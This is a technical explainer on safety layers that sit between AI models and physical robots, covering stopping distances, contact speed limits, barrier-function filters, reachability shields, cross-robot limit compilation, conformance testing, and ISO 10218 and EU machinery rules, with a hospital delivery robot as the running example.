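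Suppose the hospital robot drives at 1 m/s with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, and someone walks towards it at 1.6 m/s. The robot covers 0.10 m before braking and 0.25 m while braking, which takes 0.5 seconds. The person covers 0.96 m in those 0.6 seconds. These distances add up to 1.31 m, before any allowance for C, Z_d and Z_r.

*LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot* writes the same sum in terms of speeds and times. With v_r and v_h as the speeds of the robot and the person, T_r as the reaction time and T_s as the braking time, the first three terms are

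(v_r + v_h)T_r + (v_r/2 + v_h)T_s

Each extra second of reaction time adds v_r + v_h to the required distance, or 2.6 m for this robot. An extra half second, from a slow network or a second safety check, adds 1.3 m and doubles the required distance.

| Robot speed | Distance with a 0.1 s reaction | Distance with a 0.6 s reaction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 1.31 m | 2.61 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.67 m | 1.72 m |
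| 0.3 m/s | 0.45 m | 1.40 m |

Slowing the robot from 1 to 0.3 m/s cuts the distance by about two thirds with the short reaction time but by less than half with the long one, because the person keeps walking at 1.6 m/s whatever the robot's speed.

For a light curtain, a row of light beams that detects objects crossing it, the allowance C is eight times the amount by which the width of the smallest detectable object exceeds 14 mm. A curtain that can detect objects as small as 30 mm across therefore adds 128 mm to the required distance.

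Cameras with neural networks can distinguish a person from a cart, but they are slower than laser scanners. Bricher and Müller tested four such networks with a depth camera and a KUKA arm. They had the robot controller flash a light bulb and measured how long the camera system took to detect the flash, process the image and slow the arm. The networks' longest delays ranged from 305 milliseconds for one that locates joints to 812 milliseconds for one that outlines each body part. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 0.49 m and 1.30 m in those times. The slowest network was also the most accurate, with a depth error of 15 cm against 40 cm for the least accurate.

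With the 812-millisecond network, the hospital robot would need 3.16 m at full speed, plus the allowances. The long distance mattered less in Bricher and Müller's factory task, where the arm tightened three screws on an engine block while a person worked nearby. The arm took 22.8 seconds with the slowest network and 27.0 seconds with a conventional laser scanner. But the experiment involved one person and one task, and Bricher and Müller stress that their system isn't certified. The speed limit passed through a safety-rated controller in the last stage, but an ordinary computer and a neural network had determined it.

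A factory can also install sensors around a fixed arm. In *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*, Marvel and Norcross (2016) describe separation monitoring by external observer systems built into the robot's work area. A delivery robot has to carry most of its sensors, and people step out of doorways much less than 1.31 m away from it. If it stopped for everybody within that distance, it would be stationary for much of the day.

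### Contact at a tolerable speed

The alternative, which standards call power and force limiting, is to allow contact but keep it gentle enough not to injure anyone. According to IBF Solutions, ISO 10218-2:2025 distinguishes transient contact, in which the robot pushes a body part that can move away, from quasi-static contact, in which it clamps the body part against something. Limits on total force matter most for broad, padded surfaces, and limits on pressure matter most for edges and points.

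A simple model of transient contact treats the person and the robot as two masses that collide through a spring, with the spring representing the give in the body. If m_H is the effective mass of the body part and m_R that of the robot, the energy of the collision depends on the reduced mass

μ = m_H m_R / (m_H + m_R)

At a closing speed v, the spring has to absorb ½μv². A spring of stiffness k that may push back with at most a force F can absorb F²/(2k). Setting the two equal gives the speed limit:

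v = F/√(μk)

For the chest, ISO/TS 15066 gave a transient force limit of 280 N, a stiffness of 25,000 N/m and an effective body mass of 40 kg. With the hospital robot's 60 kg, the reduced mass μ is 24 kg and the speed limit is about 0.36 m/s. Designers should take the final values from ISO 10218-2:2025, which has its own tables.

A heavier robot has a lower speed limit, but the limit never falls below 0.28 m/s, because μ cannot exceed the person's 40 kg. An arm with an effective mass of 5 kg could move at 0.84 m/s. These limits apply to v, the closing speed, so using them to limit the robot's own speed assumes the person is standing still.

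The model does not hold when the person cannot move away. If the robot pins a patient against a wall, the patient's body cannot recoil, so the calculation must use the full 60 kg. The force limit for clamping is also half as high, at 140 N. The formula then gives a maximum speed of 0.11 m/s, which is too high if the wheels keep pushing after contact.

Bricher and Müller drove a robot arm into a force gauge ten times at each of five speeds and compared the readings with the stricter clamping limits. For their screwing task, they arrived at speed limits of 100 mm/s for the chest and hands and 50 mm/s for the head. These speeds apply only to the arm and tool they tested.

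Sharp objects lower the limits much further. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) limits the kinetic energy of an arm working close to people to 0.265 joules for a free impact with a hand, 0.014 joules if the hand might be clamped, and 0.001 joules for a fork near the face, where the worst case is hitting an eye. For a moving part with an effective mass of 4 kg, these limits correspond to roughly 36, 8 and 2 cm/s. A single speed limit for the hospital robot's arm would therefore be either too slow for most jobs or dangerous for a few. The command layer would also have to identify what the arm is holding, which is harder than measuring speed.

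The hospital robot can use these numbers, but doing so does not make it compliant with ISO 10218-2. The standard's scope excludes medical uses and the healthcare of a person (ISO, *Robotics*, 2025).

Designers can also combine the two methods by having the robot slow to a speed at which contact is tolerable, as Bricher and Müller's arm did, instead of stopping for a person. The hospital robot would then need about 0.99 m to slow from 1 to 0.36 m/s, compared with 1.31 m to stop. It would still need to stop completely wherever it could pin someone against a wall or a bed.

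### Control barrier functions

The formulas so far only limit speed. A safety filter can help the robot steer around an obstacle. It receives each command from the AI model and, if the command would break a limit, replaces it with the nearest command that stays within the limits.

Many of these filters use a control barrier function. Engineers choose a function h(x) of the state x (here, the positions of the robot and the obstacle) that is positive when the robot is safe, zero at the boundary and negative when it is unsafe. For a robot approaching a wall, h can simply be the remaining distance. The filter then requires

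ḣ ≥ −αh

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant. The safety margin may shrink, but more slowly the less of it is left. At the boundary h is zero, so the margin may not shrink at all, and a robot that starts out safe stays safe.

Usually many commands satisfy this condition. The filter solves a small optimisation problem to pick the one closest to the AI model's proposal, u_AI:

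minimise (u − u_AI)², subject to ḣ ≥ −αh

In one dimension this is easy to solve by hand. If the hospital robot drives at speed u towards a wall, the distance shrinks at rate u, so ḣ = −u and the condition becomes u ≤ αh. The answer is whichever is smaller, u_AI or αh. Suppose α is 2 per second and the model proposes 0.8 m/s:

| Distance to the wall | Limit αh | Speed after the filter |
|---|---|---|
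| 1 m | 2 m/s | 0.8 m/s |
| 0.4 m | 0.8 m/s | 0.8 m/s |
| 0.25 m | 0.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| 0.1 m | 0.2 m/s | 0.2 m/s |

The robot slows smoothly and never quite reaches the wall.

The value of α has to match the robot's brakes. A robot that follows u = αh decelerates at αu. At 1 m/s with α = 2, that is 2 m/s², the most the hospital robot can manage. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) used α = 10 for robot arms. On the hospital robot, that value would leave a 1 m/s command unchanged until the wall was 10 cm away, and the robot would hit it at about 0.77 m/s. The proof would still look correct, because it assumes the robot can change speed instantly. One remedy is to subtract the reaction and braking distance from h, so that h reaches zero while the robot can still stop.

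When the robot moves in more than one dimension, the filter can change its direction as well as its speed. If a cart stands slightly to the left of the robot's path, the filter mainly removes the part of the motion that points at the cart, and the robot slides past on the right. If the cart is directly ahead, neither side is closer to the original command, and the robot may slow down and get stuck.

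*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) attaches such a filter to a vision-language-action model. A second AI model names the object most likely to be in the way, a detector finds it in the camera image, and a depth camera measures its position. The software then fits an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) around the object and another around the robot's hand, and h is the gap between them. The paper proves that the hand cannot hit the obstacle if the perception is accurate and both ellipsoids fully enclose what they represent. But the software discards the 20% of measured points farthest from the object's centre. This removes noise, but it could also leave a saucepan's handle outside the ellipsoid, in which case the proof wouldn't apply.

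*Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative recent test, which used the same kind of filter on a real Franka arm. The arm had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer, and an obstacle always blocked the direct path. The table shows the results for π0.5, one of the two models tested, with 20 runs per task for each setup.

| Setup | Runs without a collision | Sponge task completed | Drawer task completed |
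|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0% | 30% | 45% |
| Filter | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Filter, training on varied paths | 100% | 65% | 75% |
| Filter, training on avoiding obstacles | 100% | 75% | 90% |

The filter prevented every collision but left the robot almost unable to complete its tasks. It pushed the arm into positions that the training demonstrations had never covered, and the model had not learned how to continue from there. The other model, GR00T N1.5, did better, completing 40% of runs on each task with the filter alone. Every setup used the same number of demonstrations, so the improvement in the last two rows came from the variety of the demonstrations.

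The filter was still necessary after better training. When Huang and colleagues removed it, the two retrained versions of π0.5 collided in 20% and 35% of runs of the sponge task, and in 50% and 65% when the obstacles differed from those in training.

With the filter on, the arm had no collisions in 240 runs with familiar obstacles, across both models and both tasks. This is strong evidence that the filter works, but an arm with a true collision rate of about 1 in 80 runs would still get through 240 without a collision about one time in twenty. The obstacles were also stationary, and the filter guarded only the arm's hand, not its elbow.

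### Reachability shields

A barrier function checks whether the next command would shrink the safety margin too fast. A reachability shield, like the Simplex architecture, allows the next move only if the robot could still stop safely afterwards, but the shield also accounts for anything the people nearby might do.

The shield calculates the reachable set, meaning every place that a person or a part of the robot could occupy within a given time. Suppose the hospital robot is driving at 0.6 m/s with a nurse 0.90 m ahead, and the shield checks every 0.1 seconds with no other delay.

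1. The shield considers driving on for one more cycle and then braking. The robot would travel 0.06 m and then 0.09 m, and it would stand still after 0.4 seconds.
2. In that time the nurse could walk up to 0.64 m towards it. The two distances add up to 0.79 m, which is less than 0.90 m, so the shield approves the move and stores the stop that goes with it.
3. One cycle later, the nurse has walked 0.16 m and the robot has driven 0.06 m, so the gap is 0.68 m. Another cycle followed by a stop would again need 0.79 m.
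4. The shield rejects the move and carries out the stored stop. The robot comes to rest with at least 0.11 m to spare.

The robot never makes a move without a verified stop available. In this example the arithmetic is the same as for separation monitoring, but a shield uses the robot's planned path, so it does not have to stop a robot that is driving away from the nurse.

Römer and colleagues built a shield of this kind for learned controllers. Their software turns each chunk of actions into a smooth path, and the shield can slow or stop the arm along that path but cannot move it off the path. In their main comparison, a Franka arm sorted blocks into a box while a person reached in to take others. The controller completed the task in 80% of 30 runs with the shield and 43% of 30 runs with a barrier-function filter. The filter often pushed the arm away from the person and into positions from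 which the controller could not recover. Each check took an average of 0.20 milliseconds with the shield and 0.64 milliseconds with the filter.

When the controllers ran without any protection, across four combinations of task and model, the arm broke the safety rules in every run and was in an unsafe state 56% of the time on average. An unsafe state here means that the arm had too much energy while contact was possible, not that it hit somebody. With the shield there were no violations, and the success rate was 80%, compared with 79% without it. In the fork-feeding task, the measured runs used a printed face, and a real person took part only in a demonstration.

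The apparent disagreement between the two experiments about barrier functions comes from their different obstacles. A person who reaches across the table soon moves away, so waiting on the original path works well. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, the obstacle never moved, so a shield that only brakes would have waited in front of it forever. The hospital robot meets both situations, so it should wait for a patient crossing the corridor and drive around a parked laundry cart.

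*Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (2025), a survey, describes a shield called Reachability-based Trajectory Safeguard. Engineers calculate the reachable sets for a family of possible paths in advance. While the robot is running, the shield replaces an unsafe plan with the nearest safe one from that family. This takes extra preparation and needs a reasonably accurate model of the robot.

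### Clamping, rejecting and stopping

A full optimisation is not always necessary. If a command exceeds a fixed limit, the command layer can clamp it (reduce it to the limit), reject it, or stop the robot.

| Response | When it suits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Clamp | A small excess, such as 1.05 m/s against a limit of 1 m/s | Can hide a fault or change the path |
| Reject | A command that makes no sense, such as 3 m/s | The robot needs something else to do |
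| Stop | Lost sensor data, repeated rejections or a person too close | Blocks the way and can create new hazards |

Clamping keeps the robot working through small errors. But if the AI model outputs a command of 3 m/s for a robot with a top speed of 1 m/s, the cause is probably a unit error or a misreading of the situation, and the direction may be wrong too. Clamping the speed to 1 m/s would still send the robot in that direction, which may not be safe.

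UniLabSim's *Hardware Safety Layers*, a guide to running simulation-trained controllers on real robots, describes a system that combines all three responses. The system rejects any action containing an invalid number, clamps each joint to its range, and then limits how fast the target may change. If new actions stop arriving, a watchdog timer holds the last safe target or puts the robot into a safe state. An operator can also cut the motors' torque at any time.

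The check for invalid numbers has to come before the clamps, because simple clamps can miss them. Computers represent the result of an impossible calculation, such as zero divided by zero, as "not a number". Checking whether this value is above or below a limit always gives false, so a rule such as "if the speed is above 1, set it to 1" lets it through.

The other steps also need care on a wheeled robot. Holding the last target stops an arm if the target is a position, but keeps a wheeled robot driving if the target is a wheel speed. A limit on how fast the speed can change can be just as harmful if it also applies to braking. With a limit of 0.5 m/s², the hospital robot would take a metre to stop from full speed instead of 25 cm.

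Clamping each joint separately can also turn a safe path into an unsafe one. For example, an arm with two 0.5 m links might reach straight forward past a patient's shoulder. To keep the hand on a straight line, the elbow has to turn exactly twice as fast as the shoulder joint. If the hand starts 0.5 m in front of the robot and the command is 30 degrees per second at the shoulder joint and 60 at the elbow, the hand should be 0.87 m away after one second, still on the line.

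Now suppose the elbow has a limit of 40 degrees per second. The command layer slows the elbow to 40 and leaves the other joint at 30, which is within its limit. After one second, the hand is 13 cm to one side of the line, which may be where the patient is. Each joint stayed within its limit and the arm moved more slowly than the model had commanded, but the hand reached a position nobody had checked.

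Slowing all joints by the same factor keeps the hand on the line. If both joints run at two thirds of the commanded speed, the movement takes 1.5 seconds instead of one. Römer and colleagues' shield keeps the arm on its path in a similar way. Wheels also need to be slowed together. If the command layer clamps only the faster wheel in a turn, the robot turns less sharply and may hit the object it was steering around. The command layer should check the resulting path again after any change to a command.

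Sometimes no command satisfies every limit, for instance when two people approach the hospital robot from opposite sides. The designer has to decide in advance what the robot does then. When the optimisation in Agarwal's filter has no solution, the software logs the event and runs the AI model's original command. That is acceptable in an experiment, but it removes the protection when the situation is worst. A deployed robot should have a verified stop for this case.

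### Sensor error

These methods all depend on accurate measurements of where things are. If the hospital robot's scanner reports a wall at 25 cm when it is really at 20 cm, the braking formula, with a 0.1-second delay, allows 0.82 m/s. The robot brakes on time but still hits the wall at 0.45 m/s, which is above the contact limit for a chest.

To allow for measurement error, the robot should subtract the largest possible error from the measured distance. If that error is 5 cm, the robot should treat a measured distance of 25 cm as 20 cm, which lowers the allowed speed from 0.82 to 0.72 m/s. This reduction is small, but the method requires a true upper bound on the error, which is hard to get for neural networks. Bricher and Müller calculated their bound by adding one standard deviation to the average error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, about one measurement in six has a larger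 error than that. Their position errors also grew with distance and exceeded half a metre when the person was more than about 5 m from the camera.

An accurate measurement also goes out of date. Agarwal tested this with a filter that guards the gripper, wrist and forearm of a simulated arm. When the obstacle had moved 2.5 cm since the last measurement, the filter kept 82% of the reduction in collisions it achieved with an exact obstacle position. At 5 cm, it kept 28%. The hospital robot covers 5 cm in a twentieth of a second.

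Tracking the obstacle recovers much of the loss. Agarwal moved an obstacle 30 cm during each run and counted a collision whenever the robot displaced it by more than a millimetre.

| What the filter knew | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|
| No filter | 46.0% |
| Position measured once, at the start | 30.3% |
| Position tracked by camera | 22.4% |
| Exact shape and position throughout | 18.4% |

The last row shows that sensor error explains only part of the problem. Even with perfect information, which no real robot has, almost one run in five ended in a collision. Other possible causes include the unguarded elbow and upper arm, errors in predicting how the links move, and cases where the optimisation had no solution. Agarwal therefore treats the drop in collisions as an experimental result, not a guarantee. On a small physical arm, the filter reduced contact with a hand-carried obstacle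 from 11 of 16 runs to 3.

Missed detections are worse than inaccurate ones, because a safety distance only helps if the robot detects the person. Bricher and Müller found that one of their networks failed to recognise people at all in certain poses. In Agarwal's simulations, the AI model that names the hazard picked the wrong object in 6 of 624 runs, and the filter then guarded that object instead. A designer can reduce this risk by having the safety controller's laser scanner treat every object as a possible person, but this brings back some of the needless stops the cameras were supposed to prevent.

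## Applying the same limits to different robots

Suppose the hospital buys a second robot, a small cart that delivers linen. The cart has an effective mass of 15 kg and brakes at 1 m/s², half the first robot's rate. The hospital wants to write its safety rules once and apply them to both robots and any it buys later.

Rules can describe people and the building in the same way for every robot, but someone still has to work out what the rules mean for each machine.

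### Which limits carry over

| Limit | What it depends on | Does the number carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| At most 280 N on a patient's chest | The human body | Yes |
| At least 0.5 m from an occupied bed | The hospital's choice | Yes |
| No robots in the MRI room | The building | Yes |
| Highest speed at which contact is tolerable | The body and the robot's mass | No, but the formula does |
| Distance needed to stop for a person | Walking speed and the robot's delay and brakes | No, but the formula does |
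| Maximum payload and joint torque | The robot's motors, gears and frame | No |

The contact formula, v = F/√(μk), converts the 280 N chest limit to a speed limit of about 0.54 m/s for the 15 kg cart and 0.36 m/s for the 60 kg hospital robot. If a technician copied the cart's speed setting to the hospital robot, a collision could press on a patient's chest with about 420 N, 50% over the force limit.

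The hospital robot can sometimes safely go faster than the cart. With a 0.1-second delay and a wall 25 cm away, the braking formula allows the hospital robot 0.82 m/s but the cart only 0.61 m/s, because the cart's brakes are weaker. A single speed limit that was safe for both robots in both situations would have to be 0.36 m/s, slower than necessary in three of the four cases.

The numbers also change with the load. If 15 kg of linen doubles the cart's effective mass, its contact limit falls from 0.54 to 0.43 m/s. If the braking force stays the same, its braking distance from a given speed also doubles.

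Even a forbidden zone has to be adjusted for each robot. The MRI room is the same for both, but at 1 m/s the hospital robot needs 0.35 m to stop and the cart needs 0.60 m, so the cart has to react further from the door.

### From a written rule to a safety setting

Translating a rule for a particular robot takes four steps:

1. The hospital writes the rule in a form that software can read, with a quantity, a unit and the places where it applies.
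2. The manufacturer or installer describes the robot in a profile. The profile covers its mass with and without a load, its weakest braking, its longest reaction time, its size, and the safety functions it has.
3. A program called a compiler combines the two and calculates settings for the robot's own safety functions.
4. While the robot is working, its software compares all the limits that apply at that moment and uses the strictest.

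The compiler has to lower the formula's result to account for the safety controller's reaction time, sensor error and the available speed settings. For the hospital robot, the formula gives 0.36 m/s. If the controller takes 50 milliseconds to react and the robot can accelerate at 1 m/s², the robot could gain 0.05 m/s before the controller intervenes, so the threshold has to drop to 0.31 m/s. If the speed sensor can read 5% too low, the threshold has to drop to 0.29 m/s. If the controller only offers settings in steps of 0.05 m/s, the final setting is 0.25 m/s, about 30% below the formula's result. The same adjustments lower the cart's threshold from 0.54 to 0.45 m/s.

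Some rules can't be compiled into settings for a particular robot. If the cart can't reliably determine its location, no setting can keep it out of the MRI room, and the compiler should not approve it for that part of the building. Skipping the rule would be dangerous because the resulting list of settings would look complete. The hospital could still keep the cart out without software, for example with a door that the cart can't open.

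### The strictest limit applies

For speeds, the rule is a simple minimum:

v_allowed = min(v_robot, v_site, v_contact, v_command)

Suppose the hospital robot's own limit is 1 m/s, the ward's limit is 0.8 m/s, the contact setting near people is 0.25 m/s, and the current command envelope sets a limit of 0.3 m/s. In an empty corridor the contact setting doesn't apply, so the robot may drive at up to 0.3 m/s. Near a patient it may drive at up to 0.25 m/s. If the AI model sends a new envelope with a limit of 3 m/s, the robot may drive at up to 0.8 m/s in the empty corridor, because the ward's limit is now the lowest.

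For distances, the strictest limit is the largest one. For zones, the robot may go only where every rule allows it. In every case, adding another limit can shrink the set of permitted movements but never enlarge it, so a command can narrow the operating limits even if its sender isn't trusted. Using the strictest limit also reduces the effect of some mistakes. If someone enters 300 mm/s as 300 m/s, that limit no longer restricts the robot, but the others still apply.

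However, a smaller number isn't always stricter. For example, a command that caps braking to protect a tray of glass vials also lengthens the stopping distance. Commands may therefore restrict how the robot drives, but not how hard the safety controller can brake.

Limits can also rule out every option. If the robot is 0.6 m wide and has to stay 0.5 m from the beds on both sides, it needs a gap of 1.6 m. In a 1.5 m gap it has no permitted path, so it should stop before it enters and ask for help rather than choose one of the two limits to break.

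### UAIF-2.0, RCAN and similar proposals

*UAIF‑2.0* (Caldwell, 2026) proposes a common format for this translation. A "safety contract" records which AI system may act, what it may do, when, within which physical limits, and whether anyone has withdrawn the permission. A compiler turns human-written rules into limits for a separate safety controller. The design applies the strictest-limit rule to the limits in the contract, those of the safety controller, and those that suit current conditions. If the contract allowed 0.8 m/s, the controller allowed 1 m/s and a wet floor called for 0.5 m/s, the robot could drive at 0.5 m/s.

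The principle is sound, but UAIF-2.0 exists only on paper. Caldwell released it as a defensive publication, which makes an idea public so that nobody else can patent it. A safety controller that reads and verifies contracts also needs more software and a connection to the AI side, which make the controller harder to keep small and isolated. It may be better to check the contract in the command layer and leave the safety controller with a few fixed limits.

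The Robot Communication and Autonomy Network (RCAN), an open protocol for addressing and commanding robots, is further along, with its specification at version 3.2.2. The version 1.1 draft contains the rule "Local safety always wins", meaning that no remote command can bypass the robot's own safety checks. Each robot has a configuration file that describes its type, dimensions, motors and drivers.

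That draft's configuration file does not require the robot's mass or stopping distance, so a compiler could not calculate a contact speed from the required entries. The highest user role has a "safety override" permission, which seems to conflict with the rule that local safety always takes priority. If the network fails, the robot must begin a safe stop within its "latency budget". The example file sets that budget to three seconds, so the hospital robot, moving at 1 m/s, could travel three metres before braking.

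RCAN's *Safety Conformance* page adds a "safety manifest", in which a robot reports its hardware safety features and current limits, such as maximum speed. This is closer to the profile that a compiler needs, but the reported values are only as accurate as the measurements they come from.

The protocol also has checks that depend on the AI model. RCAN's *Physical AI Safety* gives an example in which the software rejects an arm movement if the model's confidence in it is below 90%. This check would allow the movement if the model mistook a patient's hand for a cup with 95% confidence. The developers report that these mechanisms run on physical robots with a Raspberry Pi 5, a small general-purpose computer, but are still measuring how well and how fast the checks work. An undated RCAN page from the version 1.2 period listed one registered robot.

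In a more direct test of portability, Julio's xZane ran the same program on three quite different devices, from a robot vacuum to a television, and took the details of each from a separate description file. This is the developer's own report, and none of the devices is likely to injure anyone badly. The test shows that one checker can serve different devices, but not that it could calculate a safe contact speed for a 60 kg robot. DAM (Detachable Action Monitor, 2026) is another software layer between an AI model and the hardware. It is removable by design, so a robot that uses it needs a safety controller that keeps working without it.

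| Proposal | What exists | Evidence on safety |
|---|---|---|
| UAIF-2.0 | A written specification | None yet |
| RCAN | A specification and open-source software on small robots | Tests of message handling, with safety measurements in progress |
| xZane | Working software on three devices | The developer's own runs |

None of these shows that a compiler can turn one set of rules into correct safety settings for several potentially dangerous robots. An obvious test would be to compile the same contact limit for a light cart, a heavy cart and an arm, then drive each into a force gauge.

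### Testing whether a robot obeys its limits

A robot that stays within its limits in normal operation may exceed them after a wire breaks or the network slows down, so testers have to cause these problems deliberately. The table shows some tests for the hospital robot, which has a 0.1-second reaction time.

| Test | What the tester does | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Fault injection | Unplugs a scanner wire at 1 m/s | The robot stops within 0.35 m and stays stopped |
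| Fault injection | Freezes the AI model's server | The robot finishes or abandons its last valid command safely |
| Malformed traffic | Sends half a message, a missing unit or an invalid number | The command layer rejects it and the existing limits stay in force |
| Worst-case delay | Overloads the network and the onboard computer | The safety controller still reacts within 0.1 seconds |
| Test on the ward | Stops the fully loaded robot on the steepest ramp | The measured distance is no longer than the calculated one |

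The hospital can reuse the list for the cart, but it has to change the numbers. A cart that stops within 0.60 m after a wire is unplugged passes, but the hospital robot would fail with the same stopping distance.

RCAN's *Conformance Test Suite v1.2* works well for malformed messages. Each test pairs an input with an expected result, so any developer can run the tests automatically on their own software. These tests can show that a robot's software rejects a bad command, but they don't measure how far the robot rolls afterwards.

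*Making actuator-boundary safety claims reproducible (SSC + conformance proposal)* describes a prototype device, Sentinel, that sits between a robot's controller and its motors and enforces simple limits. The proposed tests include malformed traffic and fuzzing (sending large numbers of random or damaged messages to see whether the device hangs). Each test would produce an "evidence pack" with the exact settings and software version, so another laboratory could repeat it. That would be an improvement on a demonstration video, but the project was seeking funding for its first public version and had no results.

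The evidence packs would include the 99th percentile of the delay, the value that 99% of messages stay below. This is useful for comparing devices, but it is not the worst case. If a robot receives 20 commands a second, about one command every five seconds would take longer than this value. A safety calculation needs a maximum delay that no message exceeds, or a timer that stops the robot when one does.

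Testing alone is also a slow way to show that a safety function rarely fails. Showing with 95% confidence that it has fewer than 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour would take about three million hours without a failure, or 340 years on one robot. Designers therefore calculate the failure rate from component data and use tests mainly to find design mistakes.

The strictest-limit rule is an exception, because it is easy to test thoroughly. A computer can generate millions of random combinations of limits and check that the result never exceeds any of them. These tests check only the arithmetic, so they would still pass if the profile listed a 60 kg robot's mass as 40 kg.

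The final tests therefore have to take place on the installed robot, with its real load, floor and network. Robot standards divide the work in a similar way.

### Why a robot arm is an incomplete machine

ISO 10218 has two parts. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025) covers the robot itself and treats it as "partly completed machinery". Part 2 covers the finished application, including the gripper or tool, the object the robot handles and the task. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, also defines partly completed machinery, as an assembly that cannot perform a specific application by itself and is only meant to become part of a machine.

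How dangerous an arm is depends on its tool and its job. A speed that might be harmless with a sponge would be unacceptable with a scalpel. The arm's manufacturer can measure its stopping time and maximum force, and the 2025 edition of Part 1 has annexes on measuring both. The integrator, the company that combines the arm with a tool and installs it, has to assess the result. ISO avoids the term "collaborative robot" because only an application can be safe for working alongside people.

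The 2025 edition divides robots into two classes. According to Ferraro, Freda and Pera (2025), in *New standards for industrial robots*, a Class I robot must meet three conditions:

- its moving parts weigh at most 10 kg
- it cannot move faster than 250 mm/s
- it cannot press with more than 50 N.

All other robots are in Class II. The conditions refer to what the hardware can do, so a powerful arm limited to 200 mm/s by its software is still in Class II. For a robot on a moving base, the weight includes the base, which puts most mobile robots in Class II.

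The safety functions of a Class I robot need only meet Performance Level b, while those of a Class II robot must meet level d. The lower level makes sense for the bare robot, because 50 N on the standard's minimum test area of 0.5 cm² gives a pressure of 100 N/cm², which Ferraro and colleagues put below the onset of pain. But the same force on a tool tip of 0.01 cm² gives 5,000 N/cm², and the robot is still in Class I.

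Ferraro and colleagues also point out a problem for integrators when a protective stop has to halt both a Class I arm at level b and its gripper at level c. If the integrator doesn't know the exact failure rates, they can claim at most level b for the combined stop. An integrator who needs level d has to improve the arm's safety function or add a separate one outside the arm. A compiler for portable limits would need the same information, because the right speed setting is not enough if the function enforcing it is too unreliable.

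The 2011 edition required level d with an architecture that tolerates a single fault, which usually means two channels. For Class II, the new edition also allows a different architecture if the function has fewer than 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. In *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024), an interview about the draft, KEBA's safety specialists asked whether this would lead to single-channel safety systems in robots.

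The largest practical change may be the longer list of required safety functions. Nelson Shea, who leads the ISO working group behind the standard and works for Universal Robots, writes in *Warning! Explicit Content* (2025) that the 2011 edition of Part 1 required just a few and the new one requires more than 20. By that account, every manufacturer has gaps to fill, and ISO will probably withdraw the 2011 edition in spring 2027. The new list should also make it easier to apply the same limits to different robots, since a hospital or factory can expect more of the same functions from different brands.

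Part 1 now also includes cybersecurity requirements for the robot and its manual, but only where cybersecurity affects safety. These requirements cover an attack that raises a speed limit, for example, but not one that only steals production data.

Neither Part 1 nor Part 2 covers the hospital's two robots. ISO excludes healthcare robots, consumer products, and service robots in places open to the public. The standard is written for workplaces where everyone present is a working adult, so its limits may be too high for a frail patient.

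### The EU Machinery Regulation

The Machinery Regulation has a wider scope than ISO 10218. The regulation does not list hospitals among its exclusions, so it would cover a hospital robot that only delivers linen or medicine. A robot that treats patients may also come under medical device law. The regulation applies from 20 January 2027, but dealers may keep selling machines that manufacturers placed on the EU market under the old directive before that date.

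Several of its requirements closely match the technical rules above. The manufacturer has to set the limits of the safety functions during the risk assessment. After that, neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. This is in effect a legal version of the strictest-limit rule. An AI model may command a lower driving speed, but it may not raise the contact speed, even if it has learned that patients usually step aside.

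The European Union has additional rules for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that work with varying levels of autonomy. The control system must not make a machine act "beyond its defined task and movement space". Software-based safety systems must record data about their safety decisions, and the manufacturer must keep this data available for a year. It must also be possible to correct the machine at any time.

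The definitions in Article 3 of the Regulation do not include "self-evolving". A robot that keeps learning on the ward clearly qualifies, but it is less clear whether one whose neural network stays fixed after delivery does. A cautious manufacturer would assume it does, because the main requirement, to keep the robot within a defined task and space, is sensible either way.

Under the Regulation, a manufacturer must involve an independent assessment body if a self-evolving system based on machine learning performs a safety function. An AI model that only proposes movements does not trigger this requirement if something else performs the safety functions. This gives manufacturers a commercial reason to keep the safety controller separate and free of machine learning. NVIDIA's forklift design might need independent assessment because a neural network helps decide when to mute a safety scanner.

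For security, the Regulation requires protection against both accidental and deliberate "corruption". Connecting another device, directly or remotely, must not create a hazard. The manufacturer must identify and protect the software and data that matter for safety, and the machine must collect evidence of any change to its software or settings. Control systems must also withstand reasonably foreseeable attacks. For the hospital robot, these requirements cover the stored speed limits and the profile the compiler used to calculate them. An attacker who changed the robot's mass in the profile from 60 to 15 kg could raise the contact speed without editing the speed limit itself.

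Under the Regulation, a person who remotely supervises an autonomous mobile machine may only start it, stop it or move it to a safe position. They may do so only while they can see the area, directly or on a screen, and the robot's protective devices are working. The robot must perform its safety functions by itself even when it follows remote orders. A lost network connection must not create a hazard, so a robot that drove on towards a patient for three seconds after losing its connection would not comply.

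In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed how these rules interact with the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. High-risk AI in machinery would originally have had to meet both laws directly. The amendment removes most of the AI Act's direct requirements for machinery and directs the European Commission to add equivalent ones to the Machinery Regulation. These must apply by 2 August 2028. The Machinery Regulation's main application date has not changed, so manufacturers will work under the rules above for up to a year and a half before the more detailed AI requirements apply.

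The new requirements could apply to more than the safety controller. The AI Act's amended definition of a "safety component" includes parts whose failure endangers people, even if safety isn't their purpose, so an AI model that steers a 60 kg robot might qualify. A good safety controller would help the manufacturer argue that the model doesn't qualify, because a wrong command from the model would then be much less likely to hurt anyone.

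### The United States

The United States has no federal equivalent of the Machinery Regulation. Employers have a general legal duty to protect workers from recognised serious hazards, and industry standards help to show what a responsible employer would do. The main robot standard, ANSI R15.06, is the national version of ISO 10218. The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025) describes work to adopt the new edition in the United States and in Canada, where the standard is called CSA Z434.

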